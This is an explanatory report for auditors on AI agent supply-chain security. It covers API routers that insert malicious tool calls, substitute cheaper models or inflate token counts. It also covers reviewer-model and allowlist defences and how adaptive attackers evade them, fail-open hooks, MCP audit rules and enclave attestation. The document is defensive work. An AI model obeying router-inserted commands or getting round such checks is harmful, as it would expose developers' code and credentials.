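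| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

When the router made some effort to hide the change, the best reviewer stopped about half of the malicious calls. A router can also try more than once. If a reviewer blocks 51% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.51³, or about 87%. The blocked attempts would at least warn the developer, unless the developer mistook them for more false alarms.

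The exact percentages depend on three tasks and a set of handwritten attacks, and Fu and colleagues ran each combination only once. They say their figures should not be read as universal rates.

Liu and colleagues got a much better result from a similar allowlist. According to Crosley, their "policy gate" blocked all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked only 1% of 1,000 harmless commands, all of them downloads from mirror sites missing from the list. But every malicious sample fetched from an unapproved site or installed an unapproved package, which is what the gate checks for. In Fu and colleagues' set, 123 of the 400 calls created or edited a file instead of running a command, and an allowlist of domains and packages does not check those. Such a list also misses any malicious command that names no site or package.

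An attacker who knows about the gate can defeat it too, by using an approved site or a script already on the machine. When Liu and colleagues assumed such an attacker, the gate stopped none of the samples. They still call it the strongest control available now, but only as a coarse filter for obvious attacks. The allowlist has to cover packages as well as domains, or it will miss a substituted package.

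Their second defence scored each returned tool call for suspicious features. It flagged 89% of plain tampering but only about half of the attempts that substituted a package or took effect only under certain conditions. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, which would mean about 20 false alarms in a session with 300 tool calls. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, or three per session, it caught 43.5% of plain tampering and almost none of the package substitutions.

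The third defence was an append-only log kept on the developer's side. It records each request and response, the router's address and a hash of the response, and each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes. The log does not prevent attacks, but after an incident the developer can use it to identify which sessions and credentials passed through the router. It is useful only if the router and any code it inserts cannot alter it, so it should be copied to another machine as the session runs.

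### What a clean result from 20 routers means

The most recent of the three studies, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no confirmed cases of inserted code in 3,332 responses. The researchers tested 20 services offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They sent the same requests to each service and to the official provider in October 2026, and retested nearly all of the services 11 to 18 days later. To check for inserted code, they made ordinary requests for programs and setup instructions, then looked for unexpected packages, web addresses, commands and encoded text. Automated screens flagged suspicious responses, and two of the researchers reviewed them.

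If the responses were independent, this would put the rate of detectable insertion below 0.09% with 95% confidence. But responses from one router are not independent, because an honest operator will send many clean ones and a dishonest operator may wait before inserting anything. The relevant sample size for estimating how many operators are dishonest is 20.

Nine of Liu and colleagues' 428 routers inserted code, a rate of 2.1%. If the same rate applied here, the chance of finding none among 20 would be

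(1 − 9/428)²⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A clean result was therefore the most likely outcome even if the two markets were equally dangerous. At the rate for paid routers, one in 28, the chance of a clean result is still 48%. The result is consistent with any rate up to about 14%, the largest *p* for which a sample of 20 has at least a 5% chance of coming out clean ((1 − *p*)²⁰ ≥ 0.05). If 2.1% of routers inserted code, a study would need to test about 141 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did.

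These calculations assume random sampling and a test that always detects a dishonest router, and neither study meets those conditions. Most of Liu and colleagues' routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates account for most of the free ones. Wu and colleagues found their services through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches, and included only those with an English interface, payment by card or PayPal, and a deposit of no more than $15. The first sample probably includes more of the riskiest operators than an English-speaking company would consider, and the second may leave those operators out. Averaging the two results would therefore not give a rate for routers in general.

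The tests also differed. Liu and colleagues ran an agent that executed commands and carried planted credentials, whereas Wu and colleagues sent separate requests and never executed the responses. Wu and colleagues' test might have caught a router that attacks only after 50 requests, since each combination of service and model received up to 185. It would probably have missed a router that attacks only when an agent is running without approval. Wu and colleagues make the same point and say their zero result is compatible with attacks found in other settings.

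In the first round, four services showed a different fault, returning tool calls although the request had explicitly disabled them. One service accounted for 24 of the 30 calls, and the official providers returned none. All 30 named a harmless placeholder tool, and no such calls appeared in the second round. The calls could have come from the router, a provider further up the chain or a faulty conversion between formats. Whatever the cause, the agent software should itself refuse any call to a disabled tool.

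### Checking the model and the bill

Substituting a cheaper model is less dangerous than inserting code, but it is harder to rule out, and the operator clearly profits from it. To test for substitution, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions per model that the genuine model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times through the router and five times through the official service, then compared the scores.

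The test flagged 7 of the 10 services that charged less than the official price, and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 7% of the time, so the link between low price and altered behaviour is plausible but unproven. Some of the gaps were very large, with one cheap service answering 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly while the official service answered all of them correctly.

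A flag does not prove that the service substituted a model, because a router that adds its own instructions can also lower a genuine model's score. In an early trial, Wu and colleagues raised Opus's score from 6 to 20 out of 40 by removing one instruction, which told the model to refuse questions it could not answer. One flagged service that charged the official price seemed to add instructions for a coding assistant, which could explain its lower score.

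The test can also miss real substitution. To estimate how often, Wu and colleagues mixed genuine answers with answers from cheaper models in known proportions and ran the comparison 1,000 times for each mixture. The table shows how often the test detected the substitution.

| Genuine model and substitute | 10% of answers replaced | 25% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
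| Claude Opus 5, replaced by GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, replaced by GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A service that sent a quarter of its Astra traffic to Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, would almost always pass the test. The table's results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using the same cheap-model answers. The test raised no false alarms in 1,000 runs per model that compared genuine answers with other genuine answers, although those runs reused a small set of answers.

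Results also change over time. Wu and colleagues measured 35 combinations of service and model twice. Nine were flagged both times, two only the second time, five only the first time and 19 neither time. One service charging the official price matched Astra in the first round and fell 25 percentage points behind in the second. Some of its answers stated that events from the previous year had not yet happened, while other answers to the same questions were correct. This suggests that part of the traffic was reaching an older model, and a buyer who had tested only once would have missed it.

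A buyer can repeat this kind of test with an account at the official provider, a fixed set of questions from its own work, and the same settings for the provider and the router. It should collect fresh official answers each time, since the provider's model can also change. Detecting partial substitution takes more questions than detecting complete substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) scores tests for complete substitution by how often they correctly identify the model that answered, and tests for mixed traffic by how far their estimate of the share of substituted requests is from the true share. A vendor of such a test should be able to give both figures, as well as how often the test wrongly flags routers that serve the model they claim.

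Bills need to be checked both for whether the charge matches the reported usage at the listed prices and for whether the reported usage is right. Wu and colleagues could see account balances at six services, and all six charged correctly, to the cent, for the usage they reported. But for identical requests, five services reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official provider did.

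For one short question, the official service counted 36 input tokens and one cheap router counted 4,418, of which 4,224 were cached tokens billed at a lower rate. At that router's prices ($1.50 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.15 per million cached ones), the input cost about 0.09 cents, roughly 17 times the price of 36 tokens. The extra charge is tiny for one question but would add up over millions of short requests. A fixed surplus matters less in a long agent session that already sends tens of thousands of tokens. This router was also one of the six whose charges matched their reported usage, so checking the bill's arithmetic alone would not have revealed the extra tokens.

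Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the surplus came from a hidden system prompt that the router adds to each request or was invented. Either answer should interest an auditor, because a hidden prompt would change the instructions the model receives. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, 2026) also examined billing, as well as response consistency, memory and speed, at ten gateways. According to Wu and colleagues, it estimated token counts locally. A count from the official provider is a better reference where one is available, because that company sets the official bill.

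### Choosing a connection

The safest choice is to connect the agent directly to the model provider. No router can then read the traffic or change a response, although the provider still can. The team has to manage a separate account and key for each provider, loses automatic switching when one fails, and pays full price. In some regions a direct account may be unavailable. The auditor should confirm that the connection is direct, since a corporate gateway or a leftover setting can put a router back in the path.

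A team can instead run a router on its own systems. This keeps the single key and the ability to switch between models, and removes the outside operator. However, the team must maintain another sensitive server, which stores every provider key in one place. Crosley lists eleven security advisories for LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, that entered a public database of Python vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. In the most serious one, any user with a valid key for the router could make it send the team's provider keys to a server of the user's choice. None of the eleven lists release 1.97.0 or later as affected.

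The advisory also suggests a setting for teams that cannot upgrade, but Crosley read the code of one affected release and found that the setting, already the default, did not close the gap by itself. A team that ran an affected version with users it did not fully trust should replace its provider keys. It should also control which version it installs, because attackers put malicious releases of LiteLLM on PyPI in March 2026.

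A third-party router is the last choice, and it is reasonable when the team knows the operator, has a contract it can enforce and limits what the router could gain. The following safeguards are roughly in order of value:

- Turn off automatic approval, or run the agent on a disposable machine that holds no valuable credentials. Approval costs the developer time and attention, and a separate machine costs some setup.
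- Block commands that use unapproved domains or packages before they run. Somebody has to maintain both lists and deal with the harmless commands they stop.
- If a second model reviews commands, connect it directly to its provider. This means an extra account and extra model calls, and the review will still miss many attacks.
- Keep passwords and keys out of prompts, files and tool output that the agent reads, and give it narrow credentials that expire soon. Developers lose some convenience.
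- Keep a log of the traffic where the router's operator cannot reach it, with secrets removed.
- Repeat the model and billing comparisons at irregular intervals. This needs an official account and someone to read the results.

The blocking rule has to fail closed, which means it refuses a command if it cannot parse it or if the check itself breaks. Claude Code lets users install such a check, called a hook, to run before each tool call. According to Crosley, a hook that crashes or times out does not stop the call, and in a session without approval prompts the command runs. A mistyped file path can disable the hook without warning. The auditor should therefore try a forbidden command and confirm that the hook blocks it, then make the hook fail on purpose and check whether the command runs.

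None of these safeguards can detect a router that only copies what it sees. Running routers inside protected hardware could prevent copying. Responses signed by the provider would expose changes to tool calls but would not protect secrets already sent in a request. Until such protections are available, a team that cannot accept a stranger reading its source code should connect directly to the model provider or run its own router.

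## Using an open specification to decide what gets audited

Some of the routers that Wu and colleagues tested may add hidden instructions to every request. An auditor who confirmed this could report it, but could not call it a violation unless the router's operator had promised not to do it. Auditors face the same problem with much of what they see on an agent platform, because no written rule covers it. A specification supplies such rules by stating in writing how a system or protocol must behave. If the specification is open, customers and outside researchers can also read the rules and check whether the operator follows them.

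A platform's audit surface is the set of interfaces, messages and behaviours that outsiders can observe and check against a written rule. A specification adds rules, and can make more behaviour observable by requiring the operator to send notices or keep records. Everything outside the audit surface depends on the operator's good faith or on some other control.

### How a public rule limits an operator

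The current version of MCP forbids a server to vary its tool list by connection. If a tool server offers an agent an extra tool on only some connections, a customer who notices the difference can cite the clause, and anyone else with access can repeat the check. Without the rule, the operator could call the difference a product trial.

A public rule raises *p*, the operator's chance of being caught, because more people know what to look for. It also raises *L*, the loss if caught, because the operator can no longer pass the behaviour off as normal. It does little about abuse that outsiders cannot observe.

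A public rule also lets people compare independent implementations. If the rule fixes the correct answer for each input, two programs by different teams should agree, and a disagreement means that one is wrong or the rule is ambiguous. The comparison works only if the programs are independent. Microsoft shows the Python and Node versions of its Agent Control Specification software reaching the same verdict under a policy against emailing outsiders, but both load the same core, so a fault there would appear in both. An auditor should ask which code two implementations share before counting their agreement as evidence.

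Finally, changes to an open specification are public. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists what changed between the last two versions and links most items to a public proposal. The newest version deprecates the feature that tool servers use to send log messages to the agent software, and the project's policy allows at least twelve months before removal. A buyer whose audits use those messages has time to find a replacement. By contrast, nobody outside xAI could see the unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt until the bot's replies revealed them.

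Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that agent oversight mostly lacks rules of this kind. In their invented example, an attacker plants a paragraph in a news item that a financial firm's assistant is summarising for clients. The assistant drafts an email telling a client to wire money, and a busy manager sends it. Although the logs contained the whole chain of events, nobody had written a rule allowing news to inform summaries but not to produce recommendations. Kumar and Jha looked at agent frameworks, policy languages and published model rules, and found no shared vocabulary, design principles, way of combining rules or governance practices. This is an informed impression, as they have not yet done a structured survey. MCP has versions, named maintainers and a deprecation process, but it is a protocol for connecting tools and covers only a little of what an auditor cares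 about.

### Who controls the MCP specification

As of September, the latest version of MCP was dated 28 July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which took over MCP along with projects from Block and OpenAI. The new foundation's board decides budgets and membership, while the projects keep control of their technical direction (Model Context Protocol, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*).

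Control therefore rests with the maintainers. The Model Context Protocol's succession rules name Justin Spahr-Summers and David Soria Parra as lead maintainers. The maintainers at a public discussion in April worked for AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). Membership belongs to individuals rather than companies, which the protocol's governance proposal justifies as protection against capture by one organisation.

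Anyone can propose a change to the specification through a public process modelled on those of the Python and Rust languages (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The maintainers froze the July version on 21 May and gave developers about ten weeks to test it. They also no longer accept a standards proposal as final until the project's conformance suite, a set of automated checks on whether software follows the specification, contains a matching test (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

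### Sorting seven operator powers

Specifications such as MCP use capitalised words with fixed meanings. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks one that an implementer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. Only breaking a MUST or MUST NOT clearly violates the specification. The table applies the July version of MCP to seven actions that the operator of an agent platform or tool server could take. Most of the clauses in the table come from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), and the rule on credentials comes from the list of changes.

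| Operator's power | What the specification provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server offers different tools on different connections | MUST NOT | Forbidden and detectable |
| Platform presents credentials from one authorization server to another | MUST NOT | Forbidden and detectable |
| Platform relies on an untrusted tool's own label, such as "read-only" | MUST treat the label as untrusted | Forbidden but undetectable from outside |
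| Platform or tool server passes on the user's data without consent | Principles of consent and privacy | Forbidden in principle but undetectable from outside |
| Tool server changes a tool after the user approved it | Tools MAY change, and the server SHOULD send a notice if it supports notices | Not forbidden |
| Platform leaves tool calls out of its records | Agent software SHOULD log tool use | Not forbidden |
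| Platform changes the system prompt or substitutes the model | Nothing | Not addressed |

An authorization server is the service that issues the credentials with which agent software reaches a tool server.

Under the rule on tool lists, the list may vary with the credential in the request. The specification gives the harmless example of a server that shows only the tools a customer's permissions allow. But a malicious server could recognise one company's credential and offer that company a different list without breaking the rule on connections.

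The label row is undetectable because a platform that breaks the rule can look the same from outside as one that follows it. Tool servers can attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data, but these hints may not describe the tool's real behaviour (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Suppose a platform runs a tool labelled "read-only" without asking the user. The platform may have relied on the label, which is a violation. It may also never ask about any tool, which the specification permits because confirmation is only a SHOULD. Or the operator may have declared that server trusted, in which case the rule on labels doesn't apply.

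The consent and privacy principles are the weakest entry among the forbidden powers. TechInformed reports that, according to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce them. The protocol governs the connection between agent software and tool servers, so it does not cover the system prompt or the choice of model. An operator could therefore follow every MCP rule and still do the two things users are least able to notice (section 2).

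The US National Security Agency reached a similar view. Its guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, before the new version, calls the protocol underspecified. It finds that MCP leaves approvals, audit logs and the life cycle of access tokens largely to implementers, and that a trusted server can change its behaviour without a new approval. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) goes further and claims that the specification has no binding security requirements. That is wrong for the July version, which requires tool servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. But "implement proper access controls" gives a tester little to measure, so Syed's claim is close to the truth in practice.

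### Turning the table into an audit plan

The auditor can turn each row into a test or a question. The tests need ordinary customer accounts and a harmless tool server that the auditor runs and connects to the platform.

- **Tool lists.** Open connections A and B with the same credential and request the complete tool list in the order A, B, A, B, with some tool calls on A in between. If both lists change together, the tools changed over time, which is allowed. If A's list keeps differing from B's, the server has broken the rule. Then repeat the test with a second customer's account that has the same permissions. A difference there is not a violation, but the operator should explain it.
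- **Credentials.** Set up two authorization servers. Let the platform register with one, then switch the test tool server to the other. The platform must register again. If credentials from the original server arrive at the new one, the platform has broken the rule.
- **Login responses.** Return a login response that names the wrong issuer. The platform must check the name, when there is one, before it completes the login.
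- **Labels.** Offer a tool labelled "read-only" that writes a harmless test record, and note whether the platform asks for confirmation. Then ask the operator which servers it treats as trusted and who may add one.
- **Changed tools.** Alter the test tool after approval and note whether the platform asks again.
- **Records.** Keep a log of every call that reaches the test tool server, and compare it with the operator's record for the same period.
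- **Data, prompt and model.** MCP offers no test here. The auditor has to use planted passwords and comparisons with the official model, or require proof of which software is running.

Other clauses are also easy to test. A tool's input format, which describes the data the tool accepts, can refer to a file at a web address. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids software from fetching such a file automatically, because a hostile tool server could use the request to reach machines inside the platform's network. The auditor can publish a tool whose input format points to a web server they control. If the platform contacts that server, either it has violated the specification or the operator has turned on an optional fetching mode, which must be off by default. The specification recommends that this mode restrict the hosts it contacts and log each address, so the auditor can then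 ask for the host restrictions and the log.

The same document warns that the names servers and clients report for themselves are unverified. These names should not affect security decisions, but a dishonest server can still use them to detect an auditor's software. The auditor should therefore use the same agent software as real customers and, as with routers, repeat the tests at irregular times.

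Records have needed more attention since July, when the new version of the specification removed sessions. Under earlier versions, a gateway that held a session open could capture a whole interaction. Now any request can go to any copy of a server, and, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, no single component captures everything. The auditor should ask for a common identifier on each request that links the platform's records to the tool servers' records. The specification reserves fields for this identifier but does not require them.

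Last, the auditor should list every relevant SHOULD-level recommendation in the MCP specification and ask the operator in writing whether it follows each one. The contract should require four of them: asking the user to confirm sensitive actions, displaying a tool's inputs before a call, logging tool use, and sending notice when tools change. The customer can then hold the operator to practices that MCP only recommends, though hidden violations will be no easier to detect.

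Passing the conformance suite is a useful starting point, but it only shows that a library handles messages correctly. The Model Context Protocol project reports, for instance, that version 1.0 of its official Ruby library for building tool servers passes every test, but the operator of a server built with it still decides which tools to offer and what they do. An auditor can still reuse the suite's tests on a live server.

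### Other agent specifications of 2026

Several newer specifications cover the decision to let an agent act, the area where MCP offers the least. In March, the security company Gen released the AI Agent Runtime Safety Standard (AARTS). According to *Introducing AARTS* (Křoustek, 2026), the standard defines 19 points at which agent software must pass an event to a separate security program. Before a shell command runs, for example, the program receives the command and its context and returns allow, deny or ask the user. Křoustek wrote the standard because platforms expose such different information that a security product could block an attack on one platform and not be notified of it on another.

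Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has a similar aim. It defines eight moments and a policy file that works across agent frameworks. Microsoft treats any difference between its software and the specification as a bug in the software.

OpenPort is instead a gateway that agents must pass through to reach an application. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten properties that a gateway must have, many of them specific enough to test. Revoking a key must take effect immediately on every endpoint, and the record of each refusal must include a fixed reason code. An agent's request to change data produces a draft for review unless a policy allows direct execution.

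OpenPort can also tie an approval to the exact action approved. For a tool *t* with input *x*, the gateway computes the expected impact *I*(*t*, *x*) and a hash

*h* = *H*(*C*(*t*, *x*, *I*(*t*, *x*)))

where *C* puts the data in a standard order and format, and *H* is the hash function. If a person approves the deletion of three records and the agent then submits a request to delete three hundred, the hash no longer matches and the gateway must refuse. The auditor can test this by approving one action and submitting another.

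| Specification | Written by | Outside review | Conformance tests | If the check itself fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 | Maintainers from several AI and cloud companies, with public proposals | NSA and CoSAI on earlier versions, Akamai on the July draft | Public suite, with a test for each new standards proposal | No general rule |
| AARTS 0.1, draft | Gen | Public call for comments | Three levels defined; in March a test suite for adapters was still to come | The action goes ahead and the software logs the failure |
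| Agent Control Specification 0.3.1-beta | Microsoft | Open repository; the agent company CrewAI supports it | Shared test cases across programming languages | The action does not go ahead |
| OpenPort | Accentrust, with university co-authors | The authors' own evaluation, set up so that others can repeat it | Graded profiles, including tests of forbidden requests | Requests need explicit permission |

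The board of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) in January. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found that the July draft removed several risks, including session hijacking, but introduced new ones through features such as interactive screens supplied by tool servers.

Syed's document describes common weaknesses in tool servers and a program that scans for them, and an auditor can borrow its checks. It is an Internet-Draft that expires on 3 December 2026. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and publication does not imply the IETF's approval, so an auditor should not cite the document as a standard.

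AARTS, the Agent Control Specification and OpenPort protect an operator from its agent and rely on the operator being honest. In AARTS the platform reports the events, so it can leave some out. The policy check in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification evaluates whatever description of the situation the platform supplies. Zhu and colleagues state that OpenPort gives no guarantee against a malicious administrator who controls the gateway. Adopting one of these specifications is evidence of an operator's care and gives customers more behaviour to test, but it doesn't establish whether the operator can be trusted.

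The last column of the table also needs checking in each deployment. By default, AARTS allows a command if the security program crashes, so anyone who can crash the program can get a forbidden command through. Křoustek defends this default for developer tools, where delays are disruptive, and expects businesses to reconsider it. The deliberate-failure test for Claude Code's hooks also works for AARTS.

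### Kerckhoffs's principle and three cases outside AI

The usual argument for open security designs goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that the system must not need to be secret and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. The system here means the tables, code books and devices, which many people handle and the enemy will eventually capture. The key stays secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it easily.

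Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, but he did not argue that armies should publish their ciphers. A secret design can satisfy his principle, and publishing it lets outsiders test whether it does. Three cases show how much publication achieves, but they were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show how often open or secret designs fail.

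TETRA is a radio standard that police, emergency services and infrastructure operators use in many countries. The European standards body ETSI published the standard from the 1990s but gave its encryption algorithms only to parties that agreed to keep them confidential. In 2023 researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted the algorithms from a radio and disclosed five vulnerabilities. One cipher, TEA1, accepts an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits before use. An ordinary computer can try all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible keys in little time. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and attributed the cipher's strength to export controls. Customers who could not read the algorithm could not know that its keys were effectively 32 bits. ETSI later published the algorithms.

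Secrecy alone does not explain another of the five flaws, which came from the way radios use a network time signal that anyone can forge. This flaw is in the protocol around the ciphers. ETSI had always published much of that protocol, but publication had not led to a fix.

Dual_EC_DRBG shows a public flaw that buyers ignored. It is a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST included in a 2006 standard. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the traffic. The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. From its secret state *s* it outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of *sQ*, and its next state is the *x*-coordinate of *sP*. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From one output, that person tries the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, recovers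 *sQ*, and computes

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

which gives the next state and every later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this weakness at a conference in August 2007, using only the published standard. They did not claim that anyone knew *d*. The security company RSA kept the generator as the default in one of its products until 2013, when press reports on leaked NSA documents led NIST to advise against it. An intruder also replaced the value of *Q* in firewall software made by Juniper, a network equipment maker, which disclosed unauthorised code in its products in 2015. Outsiders had found the weakness within about a year because the standard was public, but too few buyers acted on it.

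KRACK is a flaw in WPA2, the Wi-Fi encryption based on a 2004 standard. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point. After the third, the device installs an encryption key and sets a packet counter to zero. If the access point gets no reply, it resends the third message, and a device that follows the standard reinstalls the same key and resets the counter. The device then encrypts new data with key material it has already used, which can let an eavesdropper work out the contents. An attacker can force this reuse by blocking the reply.

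Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven disclosed the flaw in 2017, thirteen years after the standard appeared. Other researchers had published a proof that the exchange was secure, but it did not model when a device installs the key. Windows and iOS escaped the main form of the attack because they ignored the repeated message, contrary to the standard. An implementation can therefore follow a specification and still be insecure, and a difference between implementations deserves investigation even when the one that differs is violating the specification. The Wi-Fi Alliance later added a KRACK test to its device certification programme.

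### Objections to relying on open specifications

Attackers can also read a public specification. This is a fair concern about outsiders, because some defences lose their value once attackers know them. The command filter that Liu and colleagues tested stopped none of the attacks designed to get around it. By Kerckhoffs's standard that is a weakness in the filter, and an operator shouldn't rely on nobody finding out how it works. Secrecy doesn't protect against a malicious operator, who already knows the system, so it only keeps information from customers. An auditor should still keep secret which accounts run the tests and when, because these details work like a key and are easy to change.

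Few people may read the specification. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counts almost half a billion downloads a month of its main libraries, but downloads don't measure how many people have studied it. The KRACK flaw went unnoticed for thirteen years in a far older and better-studied standard. Reviews also go out of date. MCP published four versions between March 2025 and July 2026, and the July version removed a session-handling feature that the NSA had criticized two months earlier. A buyer can address both problems by commissioning a review of the dozen or so clauses its audit depends on, in the version its vendor runs. This is much less work than reviewing the whole protocol, and any competent reviewer can do it because the text is open.

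Optional clauses are a more serious problem. Four of the seven powers in the MCP table are limited only by advice or an unenforceable principle, or not at all. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July version as moving critical responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. An operator can truthfully advertise compliance with MCP while ignoring every SHOULD. Contracts can fix this only for customers large enough to negotiate them. Smaller customers can at least ask for the operator's written answers and compare them across vendors.

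The people who write a specification may also have interests in what it leaves out. People from companies that sell models and run agent platforms help to write MCP, and the protocol places no limit on how a platform treats its prompts or chooses its model. Such limits may simply be outside the scope of a protocol for connecting tools, so their absence is not evidence of bad faith, but the people writing it have little incentive to add them. A respected standards body can publish a design that serves one of its contributors, as happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA helped develop. Public proposals help because outsiders can read the discussion and see whether someone weakened a MUST to a SHOULD, and which company that person worked for. Before relying on a specification, an auditor should look up the proposals behind the most important clauses and check whether anyone has answered the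 critics.

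## Proving that the running system is the one that was reviewed

The MCP specification includes no way for an auditor to check the system prompt, the model or how users' data is handled. An operator could publish all its source code and still run something different. The auditor needs evidence about the software that is running, from a source the operator cannot falsify. Special hardware can supply some of this evidence.

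### Why software cannot protect itself from its host

Computer scientists studied this problem in the late 1990s while designing mobile agents, programs that would carry a user's instructions from one company's server to another, for example to compare prices and place an order. Like agents on a hosted platform today, these programs ran on machines that belonged to somebody else. Yee (1997) observed in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* that a malicious server has access to an agent's complete internal state, so the agent cannot keep a cryptographic key secret from it.

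In *Mobile Agent Security*, a 1999 report for the US standards agency NIST, Jansen and Karygiannis explained that a host can watch every instruction an agent executes and can run the agent on altered software that produces wrong results without the agent's knowledge. They concluded that an agent cannot prevent its host from tampering with it but may be able to detect the tampering.

One way to detect tampering is to give the agent a list of secret keys. On each server, the agent uses a key to compute a checksum over the results it collected there, then destroys that key before moving on. A malicious server visited later cannot alter the earlier results without detection, because the agent has already destroyed the keys that protect them. But a malicious server can copy the unused keys while the agent is there. If the agent returns, or moves on to an accomplice's server, the attacker can rewrite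 the results that those keys protect.

Another method hides the program from its host. The agent's owner encrypts a function *f* and sends the host a program that computes the encrypted version. The host runs it on an input *x*, and the owner decrypts the answer to get *f*(*x*). Researchers could do this for polynomials but not for arbitrary programs. The method also does not solve the problem for today's cloud services. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of its cloud system for AI requests, a large model needs unencrypted access to a request to answer it.

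NIST withdrew Jansen and Karygiannis's report in 2018 because the technology had changed, but their conclusion still holds for software on an ordinary machine. The usual workaround is to run the sensitive part on hardware that the host does not fully control.

### Checking the code before sending anything

An enclave is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The host can start and stop the program inside but cannot read or change its memory. A remote client can't tell from isolation alone what is in the enclave, so the hardware also computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the exact software image it loaded. It then signs a statement containing the measurement, called a remote attestation, with a key that traces back to the hardware's maker or the cloud company.

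The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. To know that value, it needs a reproducible build, which lets anyone turn the reviewed source code into the same image and get the same measurement. It also needs a public transparency log in which the operator must list every release.

| Part | What the client learns | What an operator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
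| Enclave | The host cannot read or change the program's memory | Read or edit the data while the program handles it |
| Measurement, signed by the hardware | Which image is running in a genuine enclave | Run other software and claim that it is the reviewed version |
| Fresh random number from the client, included in the attestation | The attestation is new | Replay an old attestation from an honest release |
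| Hash of the connection's certificate, included in the attestation | This connection ends inside that enclave | Show a genuine enclave's attestation but decrypt the traffic elsewhere |
| Reproducible build | The measurement matches source code that somebody reviewed | Publish clean source code and run a different program |
| Transparency log | Every client sees the same list of releases | Give one customer a special release |

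The client also has to make these checks before it sends anything sensitive. If the attestation only arrives with the response, a dishonest operator could already have read the request.

### AEGIS, a router that its operator cannot read

AEGIS, a prototype that Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, applies this method to the routers that forward an agent's requests to a model provider. It runs on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. It keeps as little code as possible in the enclave, because reviewers have to check all the code that handles plain text.

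The code inside the trusted environment only terminates the client's encrypted connection, relays requests and responses unchanged, and holds the list of addresses to which requests may go. The operator's ordinary software on the untrusted host authenticates customers, chooses the provider account, stores the provider credentials, bills for usage and runs the management pages.

The two halves communicate through two calls, which have eighteen fields in total. None of the fields can carry any part of a request or response, or name a network address. The host can choose a provider, but the enclave looks up the address in its own list. The list currently has three entries, so the host's choice conveys at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per request, and the client could review all three destinations in advance.

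The checks happen in the following order:

1. For each release, the operator builds the image, signs a manifest that names the source code, the build recipe and the measurement, and adds the manifest to a public log.
2. The client checks the operator's signature and reviews the source code. It confirms that the log contains the manifest and has not dropped or changed entries since the client last looked. Finally it rebuilds the image and, if the measurement matches, pins that value.
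3. At the start of each session, a small program on the client's machine, the sidecar, sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing the measurement, the random number and the hash of its connection certificate.
4. The sidecar checks the hardware's signature, makes sure the enclave is not in debugging mode, and compares all three values with what it expects. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
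5. The sidecar sends the request and the customer's credential over that same connection. The enclave removes the customer's credential, adds the provider's, and passes the request on without other changes to its content.
6. The enclave relays each piece of the response as it arrives and then reports the token count to the host. If the provider's response breaks off, the client never receives the marker that ends a complete response.

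Verifying the connection before using it helps prevent tampering as well as protect secrecy. Coding agents often receive a response in pieces and may act on a tool call before the rest arrives, so a signature at the end could come too late. In AEGIS, the verified connection protects every piece.

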